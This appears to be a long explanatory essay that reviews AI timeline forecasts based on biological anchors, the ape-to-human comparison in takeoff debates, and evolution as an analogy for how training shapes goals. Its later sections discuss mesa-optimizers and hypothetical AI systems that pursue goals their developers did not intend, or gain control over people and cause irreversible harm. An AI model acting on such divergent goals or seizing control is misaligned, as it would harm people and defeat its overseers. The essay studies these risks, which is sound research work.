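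AI developers have since passed the unadjusted figure. A 2022 summary of Cotra's report by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, gives about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP for Google's PaLM. As of September 2025, the largest published estimate for any model was about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for xAI's Grok 4. That is about 500 times the lifetime anchor, and a single brain would need about 16,000 years to match it. Even at 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the top of Carlsmith's plausible range for the brain, a lifetime comes to 10²⁶ FLOP, about a fifth of the Grok 4 estimate.

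A human lifetime's worth of computation is therefore not enough, with the methods developers have used, to produce a system that can do everything an adult can. This is to be expected if a child's brain starts with a structure shaped by evolution, while a network starts with random weights. The result does not refute Cotra's final version of the lifetime hypothesis, since her median is still 20 times Grok 4's total. But because developers have now used a lifetime's worth of computation, advanced AI can no longer be dismissed on the old ground that computers are too weak to compare with brains. Where today's systems still fall short of people, the cause is more likely to be their training data or design.

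### Evolution's computation and the missing environment

The evolution anchor counts the work that the lifetime anchor leaves out. Neurons first appeared somewhat less than a billion years ago, or about 10¹⁶ seconds. Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ animals were alive at any time and that the average one had a nervous system like a nematode worm's, worth about 10⁴ FLOP/s. Multiplying the three gives

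10¹⁶ × 10²¹ × 10⁴ = 10⁴¹ FLOP.

The worms are so numerous that their combined nervous systems do about as much computation as all human brains. Some people also cite a figure of 10⁴⁵, which matches a separate estimate by Ege Erdil and does not come from Cotra's report. Erdil started from the energy the Earth has received from the sun and assumed that all of it went into computation at the physical limit of efficiency.

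Some people treat 10⁴¹ as an upper limit because human engineers should be able to search at least as efficiently as natural selection. Sempere (2022) objects in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* that the total covers only the neurons. Animals evolved intelligence by dealing with weather, terrain, prey and one another, so rerunning evolution on a computer would require simulating those too. He thinks the total could be too low by many orders of magnitude. Jennifer Lin made a similar objection and added that the simulated animals would need bodies to connect their brains to their surroundings.

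Cotra had considered the computation needed to simulate the environment, but thought the model's own computation would probably be the larger share, in a passage quoted in the forum discussion of *A concern about the evolutionary anchor of Ajeya Cotra's report*. As the discussion points out, that assumption is reasonable for training that resembles today's, but much harder to defend for a simulated planet.

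Ahuja and Schmidt (2023), in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, collected estimates of how much computation simulating the environment would add. These range from amounts too small to change the total up to 10⁶⁰ FLOP for simulating the whole Earth molecule by molecule. They spent about 20 hours trying to determine the coarsest environment that could still produce intelligence and how much computation simulating it would take, but made little progress. They then revised Erdil's method by assuming that life turns energy into computation only as efficiently as a human brain or body does. This gave 6 × 10⁴⁰ and 2 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP. Both figures are close to Cotra's, but they estimate what happened on Earth and leave open how much computation a simulation would require.

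Another objection is that Earth's history may have been unusually lucky, since only a planet where intelligence evolved has anyone to make the estimate. A typical rerun of evolution might take much longer, and accounting for this raises the estimate by up to six orders of magnitude.

Other considerations lower the estimate. The food supply determined how many worms there were, and a deliberate search for intelligence would use a less wasteful population. Survival is also a noisy test of ability, since a clever animal can die in a flood. Cotra points out that evolution, at about 10²⁵ FLOP per second, would match the computation used to train AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft at professional level, in a small fraction of a second. If evolution were a good guide to how much computation AI needs, AlphaStar should have been no more capable than the earliest jellyfish-like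 animals.

Because of the objection about the environment, 10⁴¹ cannot be treated as a firm upper limit. The objection matters much less to Cotra's overall forecast, because the evolution anchor has only a tenth of the weight and developers have not tried to rerun evolution. They train language models on human writing, which contains a great deal of information about the world that nobody had to simulate.

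### From a requirement to a date

To turn these requirements into dates, Cotra estimated how quickly the computation that developers can afford would grow. Epoch AI's summary describes three trends:

- The price of computation halves about every 2.5 years, until it has fallen a millionfold.
- Better algorithms halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years.
- After a rapid increase up to 2025, spending on the largest training run doubles every two years, up to 1 per cent of the GDP of the largest economy.

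The product of all three is the growth in *effective computation*, which treats halving the operations an algorithm needs as equivalent to doubling the hardware. With algorithms halving the requirement every 2.5 years, the trends after 2025 add up to 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.5 = 1.3 doublings per year, or about 2.5-fold annual growth. Suppose the largest affordable run in 2025 is equivalent to 10²⁷ FLOP with the methods of 2020. Reaching the medium-horizon median of 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP requires a 30-million-fold increase, or about 25 doublings. At 1.3 doublings per year, this would take 19 years, until 2044.

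Cotra did this calculation for the whole probability distribution rather than for a single requirement. She estimated a probability of about 8 per cent that transformative AI would arrive before 2030, 47 per cent before 2050 and 78 per cent before 2100, and gave 2050 as her median. Her results were sensitive to her inputs, and *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* lists her conservative, best-guess and aggressive probabilities for 2036 as 2, 18 and 45 per cent.

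### Yudkowsky's objection and Karnofsky's reply

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected this approach in a 2021 essay on "biology-inspired" timelines, which he called a trick that never works. His main argument is that brains and machines use computation differently, so the amount one uses is weak evidence of how much the other will need. A brain runs on about 20 watts, for example, but nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. He saw no better reason to expect it when computers reach some number of FLOP associated with the brain. The roboticist Hans Moravec had already compared computers with the brain in 1988 and forecast human-level AI for about 2010.

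Yudkowsky also expected researchers to find new methods that would make the calculation irrelevant. In 1900 nobody could build an aeroplane at any price, and by 1920 many people could, so extrapolating the cost of building one with 1900 methods would have been useless. He thought that if current AI methods would not succeed until the 2050s, people would probably discover better ones first.

Holden Karnofsky, who then helped to run Open Philanthropy, replied that much of this criticism was aimed at assumptions Cotra had not made. Her report estimates the cost of one brute-force route, training a single enormous model. It does not assume that developers will copy the brain or evolution, or still be using the methods of 2020 when they succeed, and a cheaper route would only bring the date forward. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky accepts most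 of the weaknesses that critics point out but still finds the method useful for setting limits on the date.

Yudkowsky and Karnofsky disagree less than they seem to. Yudkowsky's argument is a reason not to treat 2050 as the most likely date, because a machine may need a different amount of computation from the brain. The anchors could still set an upper limit, even if brains and machines work differently, as long as some known method would succeed with that much computation. Karnofsky's reply is weakest on this condition. If 2020 methods could not have produced a transformative model with any amount of computation, the anchors would not limit anything. Cotra put the probability that her highest anchor was too low at 10 per cent.

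### How the forecast fared

By 2026 a median in the 2050s looked far too late to many forecasters. Cotra had moved hers to 2040 in 2022. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), by Scott Alexander on his blog Astral Codex Ten, uses a 2025 report card by John Crox to look for the mistake. Crox compared the inputs to Tom Davidson's later version of the forecast with Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025 and its projections for the following years. Davidson had added the possibility that AI would speed up AI research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043.

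According to Alexander's account of the report card, Cotra and Davidson expected effective computation to grow about 3.6-fold per year, and it actually grew about 10.7-fold. Over five years this makes an enormous difference:

3.6⁵ ≈ 600, but 10.7⁵ ≈ 140,000.

The forecasters were close on spending and the price of computation, but they did not account for developers lengthening their training runs. Their largest error was in algorithms, which improved about 3-fold per year instead of the expected 1.3-fold. Multiplying this 3-fold improvement by a 3.6-fold increase in real computation gives the actual total of 10.7. The expected total of 3.6 implies a predicted 2.8-fold increase in real computation (3.6 ÷ 1.3). On a logarithmic scale, algorithms therefore account for about three-quarters of the error.

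Cotra had taken her figure for algorithms mainly from a single 2020 study of image classifiers. By 2019 researchers could match AlexNet, a 2012 network, with 44 times less computation, so the computation needed had halved every 16 months. She assumed a slower halving, every two or three years, because she thought progress on a broad task would be harder than progress on a narrow benchmark. Later research found the opposite pattern, with progress appearing slow on easy problems, where researchers have already made the obvious improvements, and much faster at the frontier. Even halving every 16 months would have given only a 1.7-fold improvement per year. Cotra had warned readers that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of the model.

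When Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model, the predicted date moved to about 2030. A rough calculation with Cotra's medium-horizon anchor gives a similar result. GPT-3 took about 10²³ FLOP to train in 2020, and the anchor requires 3 × 10³⁴. Under the same biological assumption, training compute would reach that level in about 21 years if it grew 3.6-fold per year, but in about 11 years, in 2031, if it grew 10.7-fold. The 2031 date depends on growth continuing at a pace that spending, at least, cannot sustain indefinitely.

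Errors in estimating the brain's speed have a fairly small effect on Cotra's forecast. If the brain were ten times faster than Carlsmith's central estimate, her training requirement would rise about a hundredfold, since a larger model also needs more data. At the recent rate of growth, this would delay the forecast date by about two years. Her choice among the anchors matters more, because the lowest and highest medians are 13 orders of magnitude apart, or nearly 13 years at the same rate. Astral Codex Ten observes that the extremes roughly cancel out, so using only the brain anchor with a horizon of hours to days would have barely changed the forecast.

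Some of Cotra's critics had identified the weak point. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argued in 2022 that algorithms would improve faster than she expected and that her model was overconfident because it treated several uncertain rates as fixed numbers. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist noticed that the forecast for algorithms was based on one paper, although he mainly objected to the assumption that hardware would keep getting cheaper. Yudkowsky was right that 2050 was too late, but Alexander thinks that the new kind of method Yudkowsky expected had not appeared by early 2026 and that progress had come mostly from the scaling Cotra described.

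The forecast's demonstrated error was therefore not in its biological part. That part remains untested, because nobody can compare the predicted computation requirement with the real one until someone has trained a transformative model. A corrected date of 2030 matches what many other forecasters now believe, but this is weak support because they could all be wrong together.

The evidence on horizons is also harder to interpret than Alexander suggests. He considers the short-horizon anchor ruled out because AI systems can already do most tasks that take people seconds and many that take hours, yet have not transformed the economy. But his evidence is about the length of tasks a trained model can complete, whereas Cotra's horizon measures how soon feedback arrives during training. Language models are trained mostly by predicting the next word, which gives almost immediate feedback, but they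 can do some work that takes a person hours. This is what we would expect under the short-horizon hypothesis if skills learned over seconds carry over to longer tasks.

Cotra's 2020 framework predicted that the best models of that year should be somewhat more capable than bees and much less capable than mice. This prediction is nearly impossible to check. GPT-3 could write a passable essay, which no mouse can do, but it could not find food or escape from a predator.

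## The gap between apes and humans as evidence about AI capability

Biological anchors estimate how much computation it takes to match a human brain, but not how much power an AI system would gain by going somewhat further. People often address the second question by comparing humans with chimpanzees. A human brain is three to four times as large as a chimpanzee's and has the same main parts. Yet humans number more than eight billion and live on every continent, while chimpanzees live in a shrinking part of tropical Africa. If such a modest difference between brains led to such a large difference in power, a modest improvement in AI might also lead to a large gain in power.

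The argument depends on two premises, both of which critics have challenged. The first is that the change in the brain caused the change in power. The second is that AI development resembles human evolution in whatever made the change in power so large.

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) asked whether each improvement an AI system made to itself would lead to a larger or a smaller one. He compared this to the first nuclear reactor, started in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, so the reaction grew, but it would have died out if the number had been below 1. Yudkowsky used human evolution as evidence on this question. It is one of the few records of what better brains have yielded. An important difference from the AI case is that humans could not use their inventions to enlarge or redesign their own brains.

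### Neuron counts

Brain size alone cannot explain human dominance. An African elephant's brain is about three times as large as a human's, and *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) found that it has about three times as many neurons. But 97.5 per cent of those neurons are in the cerebellum, which helps coordinate movement. Far fewer are in the cerebral cortex, the outer part of the brain, which matters most for reasoning and planning.

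| Animal | Neurons in the whole brain | Neurons in the cortex |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | 28 billion | – |
| Gorilla | 33 billion | about 8 billion |
| Human | 86 billion | about 16 billion |
| African elephant | 257 billion | 5.6 billion |
| Pilot whale | – | about 3 billion or over 37 billion |

Humans have about three times as many brain neurons as chimpanzees, according to *Can a few non‐coding mutations make a human brain?*, and about twice as many cortical neurons as gorillas, according to *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale* (2025). *The uniqueness of the human brain* (2024) puts the share of human brain neurons in the cortex at 19 per cent, within the range of 12 to 25 per cent for most mammals.

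These counts are uncertain. Three studies of the human cortex found averages of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion neurons, and individuals within each study differed by 100 per cent or more. The pilot whale's two figures come from different methods. Researchers who counted cells in tissue samples and extrapolated got more than 37 billion. Others, who count cell nuclei in dissolved brain tissue, predicted about 3 billion from their results on related animals. If the higher figure is right, an animal with more than twice as many cortical neurons as a human has developed no technology, and neuron counts are a poor guide to a species' power. Even if the lower figure is right, whales may lack technology for other reasons, since they also have no hands and cannot make fire.

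### Size and design

Yudkowsky himself thinks the difference in brain size shows very little. Evolution can change the size of an organ quickly, so if a larger brain had been enough to turn *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, into *Homo sapiens*, the change would probably have taken much less time. He attributes most of the difference in ability to better algorithms, meaning better ways of processing information.

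He still draws some conclusions from the fossil record. Modern humans evolved from *Australopithecus* over about five million years without needing a brain a hundred times larger, which counts against the idea that each further step in intelligence needs exponentially more hardware. The later steps also did not take ten times as long as the earlier ones, as they might have if improvements had become much harder to find.

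He also argues from energy use. The human brain uses about 20 per cent of the body's energy, which could instead support the immune system, for example. If a mutation let the brain do the same work with 19 per cent, and additional thinking were worth little, selection would favour the smaller brain and the saved energy would go to other uses. Human ancestors' brains grew instead, so better algorithms must have made extra brain tissue more valuable. The same can happen in AI when a better training method makes it worth buying more chips.

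This argument applies only up to the human level. Neanderthals may have had larger brains than people have today, and some people have unusually large heads but did not endanger their mothers at birth. Selection for larger brains therefore seems to have been weak in recent times, though nobody has established why. Being cleverer may have become less useful, or larger brains may have stopped making people much cleverer.

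Barron, Halina and Klein (2023), in *Transitions in cognitive evolution*, also put design before size. They identify five major changes in how information moves through nervous systems:

1. In a hydra, a diffuse net of neurons coordinates the body without a centre.
2. In a flatworm, a simple brain combines signals from the senses and sends out commands.
3. In an insect, loops feed the results of processing back into earlier stages, which makes working memory possible.
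4. In a vertebrate, several looping systems process the same information in parallel.
5. In a human, the brain can also represent and change its own way of working, which they call *reflection*, after computer programs that modify their own code.

Barron and colleagues suggest that each change in brain design first spread because it made existing functions more efficient or reliable. The first animals with such a change might have had no new abilities, but their descendants could evolve abilities that had not been possible before. The researchers present this as a possible history because brains do not fossilise, and they do not test whether size or design accounts for the gap between apes and humans. If they are right, making an AI system three times larger would not produce a gain like the one from apes to humans. Changing its design might, although tests run soon after the change could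 easily fail to show its importance.

### Christiano's reply

The AI researcher Paul Christiano answered the argument in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*. A *takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Christiano argued that chimpanzees are bad at technology because evolution hardly selected for that skill. A chimpanzee's success depends on food, mates and allies, so simple changes that would have made its ancestors much better at science could have gone unused for millions of years.

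Evolution cannot favour a trait because it will help distant descendants. It also acts mainly on individuals, who gain little by passing on what they know, even if the group gains enormously. Technological ability could therefore rise suddenly while reproductive success improved gradually. In the same way, a carmaker that had always competed on speed might discover a small change that halved fuel consumption, because nobody there had tried to reduce it. AI developers, by contrast, are always trying to make their systems useful, so they should find the simple improvements early, and usefulness should rise in smaller steps.

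Christiano's gradual takeoff would still be very fast by historical standards. He expects world output to double within a four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent per year, compared with roughly 3 per cent in recent decades. He also gave a sudden takeoff about a one in three chance, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

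In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, pointed out that the reply depends on two claims. The first is that simple changes could have made chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture. The second is that AI developers continually pursue every simple, powerful change to their own systems. Ngo gave these claims very rough probabilities of 50 and 30 per cent. If they are independent, the probability that both are true is 15 per cent.

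His doubts about the first claim start from the absence of anything like language in other animals. Evolution may have failed to select for cultural skills, as Christiano thinks, and Ngo considered this the most likely explanation, at 45 per cent. But at 40 per cent he thought it almost as likely that such skills are of little use to an animal that lacks other abilities. Experiments by Lewis and Laland suggest why. Suppose each learner copies a skill correctly with probability p. The skill then passes through an average of

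1 / (1 − p)

attempts at copying, including the one that fails. At p = 0.90 the average is 10, at 0.95 it is 20 and at 0.99 it is 100. A small improvement in memory or attention can therefore greatly extend the life of an invention, which gives others more time to build on it. On this account, culture would become valuable suddenly even if the underlying abilities improved smoothly, and a similar threshold could exist for AI. Ngo gave the remaining 15 per cent to the possibility that cultural skills were too complex for other animals to acquire.

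The history of AI also gives reason to doubt the second claim. Many researchers neglected neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's 1969 book *Perceptrons*, which described the limits of single-layer networks. If researchers overlook an important idea until computers are much faster, its discovery could cause a larger jump in capability than it would have caused earlier. Developers also train AI on tasks that are easy to measure, such as predicting the next word, rather than directly on usefulness, and hope that the resulting skills carry over. Training may therefore fail to develop some useful ability for much the same reason that evolution did.

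In a 2021 exchange, Yudkowsky replied to Christiano that natural selection adds only a few genes at a time, yet humans acquired many skills that chimpanzees lack. These skills range from metallurgy to nuclear physics, and human ancestors had needed none of them. He inferred that some fairly small change must make a mind much more general, whatever evolution was selecting for, and that AI developers could come across it too.

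This inference is sound if the skills came from changes in the brain, but it is much weaker if most of them came from culture. Christiano's reply is still a good reason to doubt that AI will make a jump as large as the human one. It does not show that progress will be smooth, because developers can also overlook things.

### What culture contributed

*Homo sapiens* appeared about 300,000 years ago and developed agriculture about 10,000 years ago. For most of the species' history, people with brains about as large as ours lived in small numbers and had no writing, cities or metal tools. A larger or better brain was therefore not enough to produce modern technology.

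The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2016) that humans owe their dominance to knowledge that accumulates over generations. He cites experiments in which young children did about as well as chimpanzees on problems about space, quantity and causes, but were much better at learning from others. He also describes European explorers who starved in places where local people lived well, such as Robert Burke and William Wills, who ran out of food in the Australian interior in 1861. The Yandruwandha people had given them cakes made from nardoo, a fern that makes people ill unless prepared properly. The explorers then gathered nardoo without knowing how to prepare it, and both died. Their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in.

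If Henrich is right, people who make the usual comparison credit the individual brain with what millions of people achieved together. Brains still mattered, since chimpanzees cannot learn algebra from books. But on his view, we should not expect an AI system somewhat more intelligent than a person to surpass humanity by as much as humanity surpasses a chimpanzee.

In 2013 Yudkowsky considered the objection that, if humans became powerful by crossing a threshold that allowed knowledge to accumulate, AI could not gain as much by crossing it again. In his hypothetical case, a thousand people who share only 1 per cent of what they learn outperform a hundred million who share nothing. But a thousand who share everything might still lose to a hundred million who share 1 per cent, so most of the benefit would come from the first bit of sharing. He replied that printing seems to have brought larger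 gains than writing or speech, although people could already share knowledge before it. He was willing to believe that humans had crossed such a threshold, but not that a species so young was already 99 per cent of the way past it.

Today's language models start on the human side of this threshold because they train on what people have written. They have already gained much of what took humans thousands of years to accumulate, so learning from culture is unlikely to give them another such sudden gain. They could gain more by adding to culture. Copies of a network can share weights almost without error, so p in the formula above is close to 1, and progress is then limited by how quickly the copies discover anything worth keeping.

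In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope rejects a related argument about learning. Evolution slowly produced human brains, which then learned far faster than evolution could. Supporters of the *sharp left turn* expect training to produce an AI system that similarly starts to improve much faster than training could improve it. One reason to doubt the comparison is that an ape inherits genes but almost none of what its parents learned. Culture let humans keep a great deal of knowledge that had previously died with its owners. AI developers already keep data, methods and often weights from one model to the next, so they have less to gain from a similar change. They could still gain something, because a language model's weights do not change during its conversations. A system that could retain what it learned on millions of tasks might improve considerably without getting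 larger.

### Measured progress in 2025 and 2026

Recent measurements of AI capability appear to give mixed evidence on whether progress comes in jumps. The Epoch Capabilities Index, produced by Epoch AI, combines results from many benchmarks into one score. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI estimated that the best score had grown about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before it. But the index shows no jump in 2025 or 2026. GPT-5 had the best score in August 2025, at 150, and GPT-6 Astra reached 167 in September 2026, a rise of about 16 points per year. That is close to the 14 points per year that Epoch AI reported in September 2026 for the preceding two years.

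Progress on ARC-AGI-3 looks very different. This benchmark puts a system into unfamiliar, game-like environments without instructions, and people can solve all of them. When it was released in March, the best model scored 0.5 per cent, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 per cent on 24 July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on 3 September using the foundation's standard software for connecting models to the test.

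A rise like this does not require a sudden gain in ability. Scores on a test usually follow an S-shaped curve, because improvement has little effect while nearly every task is too hard and a large effect once many tasks are within reach. If we treat the score as a probability of success, the odds rose from 1 in 199 to about 0.43 in the first four months and to about 1.68 in the next six weeks. In both periods they roughly tripled each month. Odds that triple every month from a starting score of 0.5 per cent produce these scores:

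| Months after release | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.5% | 1.5% | 4% | 12% | 29% | 55% |

Three results cannot establish that this curve is right, and tripling the odds each month is very rapid progress in any case. Still, steady improvement would look like a leap to anyone who checked only in March and September.

Results on ARC-AGI-3 also show how much a system's equipment matters. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent, but when the foundation tested the same model that day with software that used OpenAI's features for managing its context, it scored 99.9 per cent. Similarly, a person with a notebook can solve problems they couldn't solve without one.

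The index is better evidence about general progress, because a sudden gain across many skills should raise it sharply. But because it combines many tests, it can hide a sudden gain in one important skill. ARC-AGI-3 can show that systems acquired a particular skill quickly, but not that their overall abilities jumped.

Neither measures power in the world, which is the subject of the comparison with chimpanzees. If the comparison holds, some modest gain in ability will have enormous effects, and this is compatible with an index that rises by 16 points every year. A test that suited both species might also put humans only moderately ahead of chimpanzees, even though only humans have sent their own kind to the Moon. Christiano's forecast is more relevant because it concerns world output, which has not yet doubled within any four-year period.

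The absence of a jump in capability so far is weak evidence about later systems. In a discussion of *Sharp left turn discourse*, one participant argues that we cannot tell from today's language models what would happen after a jump, because they have not undergone one. Another replies that performance has depended on large amounts of computation, so abilities should grow gradually. This reply is reasonable while progress comes mostly from adding computation, but it applies less well to a new design or to systems that start to do most AI research themselves.

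### Dominance and survival

In *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, Klotz (2026) accepts that general intelligence made humans dominant but questions whether it helps a species survive. Horseshoe crabs have existed for more than 450 million years, about 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens*, and cyanobacteria for around 3 billion. About 76 per cent of species died out after an asteroid struck 66 million years ago. The survivors tended to be small, to have varied diets, and to live in burrows or water. Palaeontologists do not list intelligence among the traits that helped them survive.

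Large brains can help individuals while endangering the species. Klotz cites one study in which birds with relatively large brains had lower death rates and another in which larger-brained mammals faced a greater risk of extinction because they have longer pregnancies and smaller litters.

The comparison with horseshoe crabs is unfair. Horseshoe crabs are a lineage of many species, whereas *Homo sapiens* is a single species. Human-like general intelligence is also too recent to appear on any list of ancient lineages, however useful it is. Such a list also leaves out the vast number of unintelligent species that died out. Mammal species typically last around a million years, so the 300,000 years humans have survived is little evidence either way. Klotz concedes that a sufficiently intelligent species might deflect an asteroid.

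Klotz's argument about self-made dangers is stronger. Humans have created several possible causes of their own extinction, including nuclear weapons and engineered pandemics, most of them within the last century. Klotz thinks general intelligence may be the only biological strategy that does this, because it lets a species change its surroundings in ways it cannot fully predict. Cyanobacteria may be a counterexample, though a much slower one. Over many millions of years, they filled the atmosphere with oxygen, which was poisonous to much of the life that then existed and may have helped to freeze most of the planet, including the cyanobacteria.

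The argument from apes and humans is about dominance, so none of this weakens it. Humans exterminated many other species within a few thousand years of reaching new lands, and a later human extinction would not have saved those species. An AI system that gained control over people could likewise do irreversible harm even if it did not last. Whether greater intelligence would give it that control is a separate question.

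Klotz concludes instead that even a well-aligned AI system would inherit the tendency to create dangers it cannot foresee. A single species is weak evidence for a general law, and some of the dangers humans have made, such as nuclear arsenals, owe as much to rivalry between states as to intelligence. But the mechanism he describes does not depend on bad motives. A system that did exactly what its developers wanted could still help them build something that none of them understood well enough to control.

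## Evolution as a model of how training shapes goals

Klotz's warning concerns a well-aligned AI system. Many researchers doubt that today's training methods can produce one, and they often support this doubt with an argument from human evolution:

1. Evolution selected humans for inclusive fitness.
2. Humans do not pursue inclusive fitness, although they can now understand it.
3. Therefore, an AI system that developers train on one objective may come to pursue another.

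Contraception is the usual evidence for the second premise. For nearly all of human history sex led to children, so selection favoured people who wanted sex, whether or not they also wanted as many descendants as possible. Many people now use the pill to have sex without having children. Artificial sweeteners are a similar case. Humans evolved a taste for sweetness when sweet foods such as ripe fruit supplied energy, but sucralose tastes about 600 times as sweet as sugar and supplies almost none.

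Evan Hubinger and colleagues gave the argument its standard form in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They described training as a search through possible networks for one that scores well, and asked what happens if it finds a network that itself searches for ways to achieve a goal. They called such a network a *mesa-optimizer*. Its goal has to produce good scores during training but can differ from the objective the developers used, and the two may favor different behavior in situations that training did not cover. In the example from nature, evolution corresponds to training, and a human making plans corresponds to the mesa-optimizer.

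The best-known recent statement is in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in a chapter titled "You Don't Get What You Train For". According to the book's online companion, *Resources for Chapter 4*, one question the chapter covers is why training would not remove unwanted aims if they put an AI system at a disadvantage. The chapter argues against the natural assumption, as AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* describes it, that developers who keep selecting for friendly responses will end up with friendly AI. Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that he thinks failure would be fatal because people tend to die as a side effect if AI systems do not care about them and use the world's resources for their own ends.

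### How closely the two processes match

Biologists have an equation for evolution that looks much like the one for gradient descent. Russell Lande published it in the 1970s to describe how the average value of a trait changes from one generation to the next:

natural selection: Δz̄ = G × ∇ ln W̄

gradient descent: Δw = −η × ∇L

In Lande's equation, z̄ is the average value of the trait, G is its genetic variance (how much individuals differ in the trait because of their genes) and W̄ is the population's mean fitness. The *selection gradient*, ∇ ln W̄, measures how steeply fitness rises with the trait. In the second equation, w is a weight, L is the network's error and η is the step size. The second equation has a minus sign because training reduces error, whereas selection increases fitness.

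Suppose a finch population has an average beak depth of 10 mm, a genetic variance (G) of 0.5 mm² and a selection gradient of 0.2 per mm, meaning that an extra millimetre of depth raises fitness by about 20 per cent. The average then rises by 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 mm in a generation. If the finches were genetically identical, G would be zero and the beaks would not change. Genetic variance therefore acts like the step size (η) in training, but a developer chooses η, whereas selection reduces genetic variance and mutation restores it.

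With several traits, G also includes how they vary together, so selection for one trait can change another. Suppose beak depth and beak length each have a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.5, and only depth affects fitness, with a gradient of 0.2. Depth then rises by 0.2 and length by 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1.

Grimmer (2026), in *Direct From Darwin*, calls Lande's equation literal gradient ascent. But the equation describes an average over a population, and a closer match between the two processes needs more assumptions. The AI researcher Oly Sourbut showed that a simple form of natural selection takes noisy gradient steps under these conditions:

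- Fitness depends only on the genome, in a way that never changes.
- The genome is a fixed number of continuous quantities, like a network's weights.
- Mutations are equally likely in every direction.
- Mutations are extremely small.
- A single parent has two offspring, and one of them becomes the next parent.
- Organisms do not exchange genes.

A case with one gene shows why this works. Suppose one offspring is an exact copy of its parent and the other has a mutation of +0.1 or −0.1, with equal probability. If the fitter offspring wins 60 per cent of the time and higher values are fitter, the average change is

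½ × 0.6 × 0.1 − ½ × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.01.

On a slope twice as steep, the fitter offspring might win 70 per cent of the time, and the average change would be 0.02. The population moves uphill at a speed proportional to the slope, even though nobody has calculated a gradient.

Sourbut notes that real organisms don't fully meet any of these conditions. He reached a similar result for large populations that exchange genes, but he had to assume thorough gene mixing, fixed fitness and tiny mutations. In nature, fitness depends on what other organisms do, which makes evolution more like training a game-playing program against copies of itself. The blogger nostalgebraist objected that even the simple model doesn't control the size of the steps, so it is not equivalent to ordinary gradient descent.

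Grimmer approaches the problem from population genetics. In an asexual population, ordinary gradient descent becomes a faithful simulation of evolution once a programmer adds random noise with a variance of

μ² − (V(next) − V(now)),

where μ² is the variance that mutation introduces and V is the variance of the group being followed. If V stays constant, the noise simply equals the variance from mutation. Adam, a popular refinement of gradient descent, does not fit until the programmer also changes its momentum term, which carries part of earlier steps into later ones.

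These results support a narrow comparison. Evolution and training both make small changes that improve a score, and both can only favour behaviour that affected the score under the conditions in which selection or training took place. That gives the argument from evolution a plausible prior association, in Bartha's sense. But the equations describe how a search proceeds and contain no term for the goals of an organism or network.

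### Where they differ

Evolution changes genomes, and a genome does not specify a finished mind. The human genome contains about 6 billion bits, while the brain has at least 10¹⁴ synapses, or roughly 17,000 for every bit. Genes can set up brain regions, learning rules and reward signals, but experience must supply most of the detail. Training, by contrast, sets a network's weights directly. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, answering a question in *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent* (CuriousApe11, 2023), wrote that evolution mostly designs an algorithm for learning within a lifetime. He contrasted this with the views of Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, who give such learning a smaller role, and thought Yudkowsky and Soares were closer to their view.

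Evolution also provides much poorer feedback than training does. An animal's life affects the next generation's genes through how many of its offspring and relatives survive, and we can't tell from that number which of the animal's thousands of genes helped. Pope estimates that a human brain, at two updates per second, makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation. Natural selection adjusts the genome once in that time. By contrast, a language model that reads a thousand words in training has a thousand predictions graded. The difference is smaller in reinforcement learning, where a model may work for hours and receive a single score, though gradient descent still adjusts each weight separately.

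Sexual reproduction adds *recombination*, which shuffles genes into new combinations in each generation. A gene normally has a 50 per cent chance of entering any given sperm or egg, and may be combined with different genes in the next generation, so it usually spreads only by helping to build a fit organism. One exception is the t haplotype, a cluster of genes in mice that harms the mouse but reaches more than half of the offspring by disabling sperm that do not carry it. Gradient descent has no direct counterpart to recombination or to this conflict between gene and organism, because it adjusts all the weights to reduce the same error.

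Evolution also has no designer who checks the results. AI developers can test a model in deliberately difficult situations, examine its internal activity, change the training data and train again. This is one of the philosopher William MacAskill's main objections to the book's use of evolution. Developers try to produce models that behave well in unfamiliar situations, but no one was guiding natural selection to produce animals that would pursue fitness in unfamiliar surroundings.

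### Was fitness ever the target?

The essay *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* rejects the first premise as technically incorrect shorthand. It argues that selection favours particular traits in particular places, and that fitness only measures how strongly. Which trait is favoured can also reverse. Some bacteria make both a toxin and its antidote, and they kill neighbours that make neither. A strain that makes only the antidote then grows faster, because it uses no resources on the toxin. Once the toxin is rare, a strain that makes neither uses even fewer resources and has the advantage, until it becomes common enough that making the toxin is useful again. The cycle therefore contains no constant goal about toxins that the bacteria could acquire.

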